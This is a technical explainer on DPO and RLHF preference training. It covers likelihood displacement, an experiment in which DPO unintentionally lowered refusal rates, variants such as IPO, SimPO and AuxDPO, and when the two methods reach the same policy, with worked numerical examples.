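Computing the loss for each pair takes four numbers, the log probabilities of both responses under the policy and under the reference model. Each is a sum over the tokens of a response already in the dataset, so the policy generates nothing during training. The loss is a differentiable function of the policy's probabilities, so training needs no policy-gradient estimates, advantages or value network. It resembles supervised fine-tuning with a second, frozen network alongside. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert explains that developers can run the reference model over the dataset once, store its log probabilities, and then train with only the policy in memory. He adds that DPO became popular only after developers had worked out suitable data and settings, notably surprisingly low learning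 rates.

The judge labels whole responses, but the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so each token has its own share of it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, illustrated this with a summary of a post about a job offer. They changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit rewards of a DPO-trained model changed at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere. This qualitative example suggests that DPO can learn which part of a response was wrong from labels on whole responses. GRPO, by comparison, gives every token in a response the same advantage.

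Unlike supervised fine-tuning, DPO uses half of each update to lower the probability of the rejected response. The loss does not specify which responses should gain that probability.

### An example with a response the judge never saw

Suppose beta is 1 and a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The judge prefers B to A in 75% of its comparisons, none of which include C.

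A reward model that fits these labels scores B higher than A by log 3, or about 1.10. It also gives C a score, although the labels contain nothing about C. If C scores the same as A, the closed-form solution multiplies the reference probabilities of A, B and C by 1, 3 and 1, which gives 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. Dividing these by their sum, 1.6, gives the best policy's probabilities, 0.3125, 0.5625 and 0.125.

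DPO fits the same labels by tripling the ratio of B's probability to A's, from 0.6 under the reference model to 1.8. Any policy with this ratio has the lowest possible loss. The table compares four policies and, for the last three, gives the score for C that would make RLHF produce the same policy.

| Policy | A | B | C | Ratio of B to A | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.693 |
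| C scores the same as A | 0.3125 | 0.5625 | 0.125 | 1.8 | 0.562 |
| C scores halfway between A and B | 0.286 | 0.515 | 0.198 | 1.8 | 0.562 |
| C scores 3.76 above A | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 1.8 | 0.562 |

The last policy gives 86% of the probability to C, which no judge has assessed. RLHF can also produce this result if the reward model overrates C by enough. The labels don't determine C's probability under either method, but the methods differ in what does. In RLHF, the reward model scores C based on what C has in common with responses in other pairs, and the developer can look at that score before reinforcement learning begins.

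In DPO, the course of training determines where C ends up. If the policy had a separate adjustable score for each response, each DPO step would raise B's score and lower A's by the same amount without changing C's. Training would then end at the third row of the table, with C almost where it started. In a real language model, all responses depend on the same parameters, so a step that raises B and lowers A also moves C, in a direction the loss does not control.

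*C2-DPO* (2025) points out that each pair involves two probabilities but places only one constraint on them, which a policy can satisfy even while both fall to nearly zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case. If a dataset contains one label for A over B and another for B over A, a policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B minimises the DPO loss, and so does one that puts all of it on a third response.

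### Why the chosen response can become less likely

In the last row of the table, B has won most of its comparisons, yet its probability has dropped from 0.3 to 0.09. The same thing often happens in real training runs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss falls as intended, but so does the average log probability of the chosen responses. In the run that *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots, the chosen response's log probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected one's falls throughout.

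The loss allows the chosen response to become less probable because it depends only on the gap between the two responses. If both log probabilities fall by the same amount, the loss stays the same. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this property likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. They point out that a fine-tuned model starts with both responses far more probable than meaningless text, so both probabilities can fall a long way. Once the gap is wide enough, the weight on the pair is close to zero, and training on it does almost nothing to make the chosen response more probable again.

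Lowering the rejected response's probability also widens the gap faster than raising the chosen one's, because the loss uses log probabilities. Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02. Adding one percentage point to the chosen response widens the log gap by about 0.10, whereas taking one point from the rejected response widens it by 0.69. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) identifies this asymmetry and notes that DPO can reduce its loss by lowering the rejected response's probability alone, whatever happens to the chosen one's. When both probabilities fall, responses outside the dataset become more likely.

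None of this explains why the probability of the chosen response should fall. Razin and colleagues trace the fall to similarity between the two responses inside the model. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by multiplying these numbers by the token's weights and adding the results. Suppose, as a simplification, that only one number matters, and that the tokens "Yes", "No" and "Never" have weights of 1, −1 and −2 on it. A judge prefers "No" to "Never". Raising the number by one lowers the score of "Never" by two and the score of "No" by one, so "No" rises relative to "Never", as the label requires. But the score of "No" has still fallen, while the score of "Yes" has risen by one.

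Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, and training also changes the weights, but the principle carries over. In a simplified model of training on a single pair of one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that other tokens gain probability according to how closely their weights align with the difference between the chosen token's weights and the rejected token's. When the two tokens are nearly synonyms, subtracting one's weights from the other's removes most of the meaning they share. The remaining difference can point in almost any direction, including towards the opposite answer.

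They tested this on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, where each answer is one token. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on the preferred answers, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. The probabilities below show the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference trained | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
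|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", and another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

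Where the two answers were opposites, the probability moved to forms of the preferred answer that differ only in capitals or a leading space, so the displacement was harmless. Where the answers were near-synonyms, much of it moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses or interference between many training examples, but all of these runs used one prompt and one-token answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a milder effect. A single gradient step left an unrelated response almost unchanged but also raised the probability of semantically similar responses outside the pair.

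For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure that predicts which pairs will cause displacement, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the hidden embeddings $h$ along each response and compares the two totals:

$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h^{w}_{k},\; \sum_{k} h^{l}_{k} \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_{k} h^{w}_{k} \Big\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the two totals point in the same direction, and the second subtracts the chosen response's similarity to itself. To test the measure, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each set. Training on the low-scoring sets raised the chosen responses' log probabilities, while training on the higher-scoring sets lowered them, and the drop grew with the scores. Two simpler measures,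 the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final embeddings, did not predict displacement.

### How DPO made two models refuse less often

One-token answers are an artificial case, so Razin and colleagues also tested displacement on a task where it could do harm. They tried to make two models that had already had safety training, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more reliably. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe request in the SORRY-Bench collection, and a judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a small reward model broke ties.

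DPO then lowered the refusal rate, which it was meant to raise. On the training prompts, Gemma's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Because the models already refused most of the time, more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals, like "No" over "Never" but longer. Training made the rejected refusal less likely, but the preferred one became less likely too, and compliance with the request became more likely. The refusal rate also fell when DPO used only the pairs of two refusals, or only the pairs of two non-refusals.

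The harm didn't depend on how the ties were broken, since choosing at random gave similar results. The labels also never favoured a non-refusal over a refusal. A judge can therefore label every pair correctly and still produce a dataset that trains the policy in the wrong direction, if the pairs are too alike. Inspecting the labels alone doesn't reveal this problem, because the file records a refusal's win over another refusal in the same way as its win over a harmful answer.

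### When a fall accompanies improvement

A fall in the chosen response's probability is not always a fault. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that it should be expected under the usual procedure. Their argument starts from the average implicit reward over responses sampled from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

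This average is zero at the start of training, and any change to the policy makes it negative. Even for the well-behaved policy in the second row of the three-response table, where B has gained, the average log ratio, weighted by the reference probabilities, is about −0.14.

The result applies to chosen responses because of how developers often prepare the reference model. When the model that wrote a dataset's responses is unavailable, the original DPO paper recommends first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses. Those responses are then roughly a sample from the reference model, so their average log probability has to fall. Rafailov and colleagues checked this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. With the fine-tuning step, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell while the gap between them grew. Without it, the average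 implicit reward showed little trend, and the implicit rewards of chosen responses stayed above zero.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues found that as the chosen responses became less likely, GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries increasingly often up to a point, after which further training made them worse. They conclude that some decline in likelihood is "even necessary for improvement". This is close to true by definition in their set-up, because the decline approximately measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and a policy that has not moved cannot have improved.

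The argument is about an average, so the failures that Razin's team found can still occur. It doesn't establish which responses gain the probability that the chosen ones lose. It also can't be the whole explanation, because the one-token experiments showed displacement in base models that hadn't gone through the fine-tuning step. Razin and colleagues accept, though, that displacement is probably often harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO has improved many models. A falling log probability is therefore weak evidence of trouble, and a developer learns more by reading samples from the trained policy.

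### Remedies for harmful displacement

The most direct remedy is to remove the pairs that cause it. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their refusal pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted so that the filter would not favour responses of a particular length. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rates dropped again when they kept more. Computing the scores takes just one pass of the model over the dataset. But the filter discards most of the judge's labels, so a developer who pays for each label would do better to collect pairs of clearly different responses. A second dataset, in which people had labelled responses from a varied set of models, caused no displacement even without filtering.

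Other remedies change the loss instead of the data. Some methods, such as DPO-Positive by Pal and colleagues, add a term to keep the chosen response's probability up. In its simplest form, this term is the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The policy can then no longer lower the probability of both responses without a penalty. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding a supervised term prevented the drop, but filtering the data raised refusal rates more.

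A supervised term also pulls the policy towards imitating the chosen responses, which may not be good in absolute terms. Guo and colleagues looked for a remedy within DPO and showed that its loss, taken over all possible pairs, splits into two parts. One part raises the probability of responses that win more than half of their comparisons and lowers the probability of the rest. The other part keeps the policy close to the reference model and uses no labels. Standard DPO computes the second part only on the labelled pairs, so it doesn't restrain the policy on responses outside those pairs.

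Their method, PRO, applies the restraint to every response by treating all the unlabelled ones as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. When a best policy exists under the complete restraint, it multiplies the probabilities of all unlabelled responses by the same factor, those of preferred responses by a larger factor, and those of dispreferred responses by a smaller one. This excludes the policy that gives C 86% in the three-response example, because that policy multiplied C's probability by 4.3 and reduced the probability of B, the preferred response, to 0.3 of its former value. In their experiments, PRO reduced the problem and performed at least as well as DPO.

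*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the original objective with other measures of distance, chosen to make the loss resist displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue and links it to pairs with a weak or ambiguous preference signal. Instead of relying on a fixed DPO-style loss, it proposes searching for small perturbations that make the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely.

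### What IPO and SimPO change in the loss

In the three-response example, the judge sometimes preferred A, which kept the best gap between A and B finite. Most datasets contain each comparison only once, so every preference looks certain. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if B beats A in every recorded comparison, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite gap to fit the data, and the best policy gives A a probability of zero whatever the value of beta. But the true preference may be much weaker. If judges prefer B 80% of the time, three independent labels will all favour B about half the time.

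In theory, RLHF has the same problem, since fitting the same labels perfectly would require an infinite gap between the reward model's scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the labels, the gap stays finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

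Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), swaps the logistic loss for a squared error with a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2$$

The coefficient $\tau$ serves the same purpose as beta. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the target gap is 5, so the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's should grow about 148-fold. The IPO loss rises once the gap passes the target, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens. In summarisation experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model than DPO under the same constraint.

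IPO doesn't prevent displacement, though, because its loss also depends only on the gap. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities near its reference value, but doesn't keep the individual probabilities near theirs. Razin and colleagues found similar displacement when they repeated their one-token experiments with IPO.

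SimPO changes the score instead of the shape of the loss. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, object that DPO trains a ratio to the reference model, while a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities alone. A chosen response can have the higher implicit reward and still be the less likely of the two. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log probability per token in only about half of their training pairs. SimPO uses this average as the score:

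$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma \right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. Every extra token lowers a response's total log probability, so without dividing by $|y|$, a long chosen response would need inflated probabilities to beat a short rejected one. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the model wrote longer and worse text. The margin $\gamma$ trains the model to favour the chosen response by a clear amount. When the researchers raised the margin, quality first improved and then declined.

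SimPO needs no reference model, which saves memory but removes the only term that ties the policy to its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data to keep the policy from drifting, and they measured a low KL divergence. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. As with DPO and IPO, SimPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so both responses can become less likely. Lambert considers the choice among such variants far less important than the initial model and the data.

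## When the two methods reach the same policy and when they do not

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO reaches the same policy as RLHF, but only for a policy that can be any distribution over responses. Some limits of real networks and finite datasets favour RLHF, and others favour DPO.

### The conditions for exact equivalence

Call the hidden score behind the judge's labels the true reward. Four conditions are together enough for both methods to end at the same policy:

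1. Some setting of the policy's parameters produces the best policy for the true reward.
2. Some setting of the reward model's parameters produces the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt.
3. The labels are unlimited, follow the Bradley-Terry model and cover every response that the reference model can produce.
4. Training finds the exact optimum of every loss.

Under these conditions the reward model recovers every gap between true rewards, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for those rewards. The same policy minimises the DPO loss, because the gaps between its implicit rewards equal the true gaps. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) use this case as their baseline in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* and then relax the conditions. They judge each policy by RLHF's KL-penalised objective, computed with the true reward.

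The third condition rules out cases like the earlier one, where no label involved response C and many policies fitted the labels equally well. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO loss has exactly one minimiser when the reference model and the procedure for sampling pairs both give every response a positive probability.

A related result in *RLHF and IIA* (2023) doesn't need unlimited labels. If some reward function minimises the reward-model loss on a dataset, the best policy for that reward function also minimises the DPO loss on that dataset. No such reward function exists if a response loses all its comparisons, because the best-fitting reward gap is then infinite.

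Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for a different condition in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. The methods are equivalent, they argue, only if the best RLHF policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, which may not happen if the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 1% and the rejected one 20%, the true reward gap is one point and beta is 1. The best RLHF policy multiplies the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by 2.7, which still leaves the rejected response about seven times as probable.

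But DPO stops at the same ratio if its labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, which here means that 73% of them favour the chosen response. In their proof that the methods diverge, Yang and colleagues give DPO labels that never contradict one another, while RLHF optimises the true reward with its finite gap. DPO then widens the gap without limit whether or not their condition holds, so the divergence comes from giving the two methods different information. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra of the DPO derivation works with or without the condition.

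A policy can match RLHF exactly and still prefer the response that the judge rejected. The paper that points this out adds a margin to the DPO loss to prevent it, which changes the objective that DPO shares with RLHF.

### A policy that cannot represent the optimum

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters can represent the target. Shi and colleagues use an example with three responses to illustrate how misspecification affects a policy. The first two responses each have a true reward of 12, and the third has a reward of 0. Beta is 1, and the reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The best unrestricted policy would split nearly all its probability between the first two.

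The policy in the example has only one adjustable number, $x$, which can range from −4 to 4:

$$\pi(1) \propto e^{x/2}, \qquad \pi(2) \propto e^{-x/2}, \qquad \pi(3) \propto 1$$

Raising $x$ favours the first response over the second, and lowering it does the opposite. The third response's probability is always between theirs, so it can be low only if the policy strongly favours one of the two good responses and rarely produces the other.

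RLHF does this by learning the true reward with an unrestricted reward model and then using reinforcement learning to search the available policies. At $x = 4$ the first response has a probability of 87%, the third has 12%, and the objective rises from 8.0 to about 9.9. DPO stays at $x = 0$, where all three responses are equally likely. Moving $x$ in either direction fits one good response's wins over the third better, but it fits the other's wins worse and wrongly favours one of two responses that tie. The reference policy therefore fits the labels better than any other available policy, even though it is far from the best on the objective.

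In online DPO, the policy keeps generating new pairs during training. Shi and colleagues prove that one form of it also stays at $x = 0$ in this example, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its updates close to those of RLHF. More generally, if the reward model can represent the true reward and training is exact, RLHF finds the best policy in the class, and DPO can at most match it.

### A reward model that cannot represent the true reward

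The same example favours DPO if the restriction applies to the reward model instead. Suppose the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model must score the third response halfway between the other two. The first two tie in the labels, so the best fit gives them equal scores, and the third gets that score too. With all three rewards equal, reinforcement learning leaves the policy at the reference model. DPO doesn't use this reward model, so it can fit all the true gaps and reach the best policy.

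When the reward model and the policy are both misspecified, the outcome depends on which reward functions each can express. If the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can express the same set of functions, both methods fit the same function to the labels and end at the same policy. Online DPO can beat both in this case because it fits the reward on responses that the current policy produces.

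If one class is larger than the other, either method can win. In one construction where RLHF wins, the true rewards are 1, 1 and 0, beta is 0.1, and the reward model can express only one function, which wrongly scores the first response well above the second. This error happens to push the policy away from its useless compromise, and RLHF reaches an objective of 0.729, compared with 0.667 for DPO. In another construction, the reward model is more flexible than the policy but doubles the gaps between the true rewards, so the policy moves further than it should and RLHF does worse than DPO. These constructions prove that no general ranking exists, but they don't show how often each outcome occurs in practice.

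### Tests with GPT-2 Large

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward and ran every experiment with three random seeds.

In the strong reward condition, RLHF used the true reward. In the weak one, it used a reward model in which only the last block of layers and the linear head were trained. The policy was weakened by freezing the first half of its blocks.

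| Policy | Reward model | Theory, with exact training | Result with GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Equal | RLHF ahead, by more as the scale of the rewards grew |
| Weak | Strong | RLHF at least as good | RLHF ahead |
| Strong | Weak | DPO at least as good | DPO ahead |
| Weak | Weak | Either can win | DPO ahead |

The results agree with the theory where it predicts a winner. In the first row, the theory attributes RLHF's lead to how training proceeds. Online DPO's updates approximate RLHF's less well when reward gaps are large, and the researchers raised the reward scale from 0.4 to 4, which widened those gaps. They attribute the result in the last row to an especially weak reward model.

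The experiments differ from ordinary practice in two ways. The RLHF runs replaced PPO with a regression loss on pairs of responses sampled from the current policy. This loss trained the difference in implicit reward between the two responses to match the difference in their reward model scores. The DPO runs used online DPO instead of training on a fixed dataset.

In the tests with a weak reward model, part of DPO's lead may come from better labels. DPO received preference probabilities computed from the true reward, which was also the standard of success, while the weak reward model learned from the dataset's own safety labels.

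### How accurate labels can make a DPO policy worse

In the example of the misspecified policy, DPO fails to improve on the reference model. Gopalan and colleagues show that it can also do worse. They begin with a general description of what DPO fits. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit rewards that the policy can express, and let $n_{ij}$ be the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$. With unlimited labels, DPO finds

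$$r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P^*(i \succ j) \,\|\, P_r(i \succ j)\big)$$

Here $P^*$ is the judge's true preference probability and $P_r$ is the one implied by $r$. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy can express. If the true reward is in that set, the sum falls to zero and the counts make no difference. If it isn't, some errors remain, and the counts determine which pairs DPO fits best. How the pairs were collected then affects the final policy even when every label is accurate.

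Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is the best. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the policy again has a single parameter:

$$\pi_\theta(1) \propto e^{\theta}, \qquad \pi_\theta(2) \propto e^{-\theta}, \qquad \pi_\theta(3) \propto 1$$

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The judge correctly prefers the first, and DPO fits this preference by raising $\theta$. But raising $\theta$ also lowers the probability of the second response, and too few comparisons involve that response to prevent this.

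The table gives the results for beta = 1. The DPO rows assume unlimited labels in exactly the right proportions, and the last column shows the objective that both methods are meant to maximise.

| Policy | First (reward 2) | Second (reward 3) | Third (reward 1) | Average reward | After KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, first against third only | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
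| DPO, first against second only | 0.186 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| DPO, second against third only | 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

In the second row, DPO makes the first response seven times as probable as the best one, and the average reward falls below its starting value. This is worse than likelihood displacement, because the policy ranks the first two responses in the wrong order. Neither poor coverage nor gradient descent is the cause, since the reference model gives all three responses the same probability and the policies shown are the exact minimisers of the loss.

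RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot lower the average reward below the reference policy's. The reference policy is always available and has no KL penalty, so any policy that beats it on the objective must have at least as high an average reward. Unlike DPO, RLHF's second stage weights a response by how often the policy produces it, whatever its share of the labelled pairs. Gopalan and colleagues give an example for large $\beta$, where the policy can move only a little. RLHF moves $\theta$ by about $-1/(2\beta)$, while DPO trained mostly on comparisons between the first and third responses moves it by $1/\beta$, twice as far and in the wrong direction.

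RLHF's advantage over DPO here depends on an accurate reward model. A reward model with a separate score for each response can learn all three scores from a lopsided dataset, provided that even the rare pairs appear often enough. If no comparison included the second response, the data would not determine its score, and RLHF could fail as well. A reward model with the same single parameter as the policy would reproduce DPO's error exactly.

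### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a remedy that keeps the single training stage. In the loss, it adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. The offsets can account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot represent, so fitting the labels no longer requires distorting the policy's probabilities.

Without a constraint, the offsets could fit all the labels by themselves and leave nothing for the policy to learn. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that, to a first approximation, would not change the policy if RLHF added them to the reward. In the example, the first two responses must have the same offset relative to the third. Fitting the true gaps then requires both offsets to be 1.5 and $\beta\theta$ to be −0.5. The first response leads the third by −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 point, and the second leads it by 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 points.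 Because every pair fits exactly, the counts no longer affect the result.

AuxDPO's policy matches RLHF's when beta is large, but the approximation is poor when a smaller beta lets the policy move further from the reference policy. With beta at 1, AuxDPO would set $\theta$ to −0.5, whereas the best RLHF policy has a $\theta$ of about −1.0. For large models, AuxDPO enforces the constraint only approximately, through a penalty on each batch.

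The researchers trained three models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. IPO and DPO-Positive reached 31.7% and 32.6%. When they trained on pairs made from MMLU-Pro, the gap between DPO and AuxDPO was smaller, at 46.6% and 52.0%.

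AuxDPO's advantage was also pronounced when training changed only a small part of the network. This fits the explanation, since a policy with fewer trainable parameters can express fewer reward functions. But the comparisons were with other direct methods, so they don't establish that AuxDPO matches RLHF on real language models. They also don't separate the effect of correcting misspecification from any other benefit of the offsets.

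### Why the policy may need more labels

Even when both models can represent their targets, one target may be harder to learn from a limited number of labels. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy's target is harder because the policy generates a response one token at a time. Its choice of first token must already account for what is likely to follow, whereas a reward model scores a finished response.

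Suppose an answer about South Africa's president earns a reward of 1 if its second word is "Ramaphosa" and 0 otherwise, and beta is 1. The reference model follows "Cyril" with "Ramaphosa" 90% of the time, but follows "President" with it only 20% of the time. The reward model only has to recognise one word. The best policy also has to raise the probability of "Cyril" relative to "President" by a factor of 1.9, although the reward doesn't depend on the first word. That factor comes from the value function, which for a partial response $a$ and its possible continuations $b$ is

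$$v(a) = \beta \log\, \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid a)}\big[\exp\big(r(a, b)/\beta\big)\big]$$

The value function depends on both the reward and the reference model's behaviour, so it can be complicated even when the reward is simple. This may also explain why developers can use a small reward model with a much larger policy, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

To turn the argument into a theorem, Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which each response has two tokens. The model describes the first token by $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect its direct reward. The value function depends on many features, so the policy has to estimate about $d$ weights while the reward model has to estimate only $k$. With $n$ labelled pairs, the mean squared error in the estimated reward gaps is of the following order:

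$$\text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{reward model: } \frac{k \log d}{n}$$

With 1,000 features of which ten matter, DPO's error is about 14 times as large as the reward model's, ignoring constants. The gap shrinks quickly as more features matter. Shi and colleagues argue that real rewards are sparse, citing work in which a reward model could rely on 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. If 5% of 4,096 features matter, DPO's error is only about 2.4 times as large by the same formula.

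The construction is narrow. The second token copies the first in every labelled response, the correct weights for the second token are already known during training, and the theorem does not extend to three or more tokens. The reward model reaches the lower error only with an estimator that is given the number of relevant features and searches for the best set of that size. Ordinary reward-model training does not limit the number of features in this way.

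Searching all sets of features is impractical when there are many, so the paper also analyses a faster estimator that penalises large weights. Its guaranteed error is of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which falls much more slowly as the number of labels grows. The lower bound on DPO's error holds only when $n$ is larger than about $d^2$. With 1,000 features, ten that matter and 10 million labels, the formulas give 0.000007 for the exhaustive search, 0.0001 for DPO and 0.0026 for the faster estimator. The faster estimator's true error may be lower than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't prove that it beats DPO when $n$ is this large.

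In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, either as an ordinary reward model or with DPO. When labels were few, the reward model recovered the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, for both overall quality and safety. This gives some independent support to the general claim that the policy has more to learn, but it doesn't test the theorem's rate, because neither run used a special estimator for sparse rewards.

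### Whether PPO's solutions are a proper subset of DPO's

According to a theorem by Xu and colleagues, every policy that PPO can reach through a reward model trained on a dataset also minimises the DPO loss on that dataset, but PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. If this were true of language models, DPO would have all of RLHF's failures and some of its own.

The first half follows from the derivation of DPO, again assuming that the reward-model loss has a minimiser and that the policy can be any distribution.

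Xu and colleagues give an example with three responses in which DPO can reach a policy that PPO cannot. The reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only label in the dataset marks the first response as better than the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the first two responses. PPO cannot reach this policy because the best policy for any reward multiplies each reference probability by some factor, so the third response's probability stays at zero.

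Language models compute their probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every token, and therefore every response, a probability above zero. Suppose the reference model gave the third response a probability of one in a billion. No label covers this response, so its score can take any value without affecting the reward model's loss. With beta at 0.1, a score 2.2 points above the first response's would make PPO's best policy nine times as likely to give the third response as the first, just as in the DPO policy. The same reasoning applies to every DPO solution with positive probabilities, because its implicit reward minimises the reward-model loss and the policy is the best one for that reward. When the reference model gives every response a positive probability, the two methods therefore have the same set of solutions with positive probabilities, so PPO's set is not a proper subset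 of DPO's.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives a similar counterexample, in which the reference model gives zero probability to one of three responses. A policy can fit the true rewards closely on the other two and still have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model, because it gives the third some probability. With a softmax reference model, the divergence would be finite but could be very large. The third response must also be absent from the labels. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* shows that, for responses in the dataset, a DPO minimiser gives zero probability exactly when the reference model does.

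The counterexample still points to a practical difference. Long strings of nonsense can have reference probabilities far below one in a billion. If a string's reference probability is $10^{-200}$, the reward model would have to score it about 46 points above the first response, again with beta at 0.1. A gap that large is far outside the range of a reward model whose scores have been rescaled to a variance of 1. DPO's implicit reward has no comparable limit on responses outside the dataset.

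Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight possible responses, with labels for only some of the pairs. Both DPO and the learned reward model overvalued some responses that the labels didn't cover. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probabilities of these responses low and learned the best policy. The KL penalty helped PPO because it applied to responses that the policy generated during training, including those without labels. The subset theorem can't explain this result, because the reference model gave the response a positive probability. The result depended on how each network generalised from the labels to responses without them.

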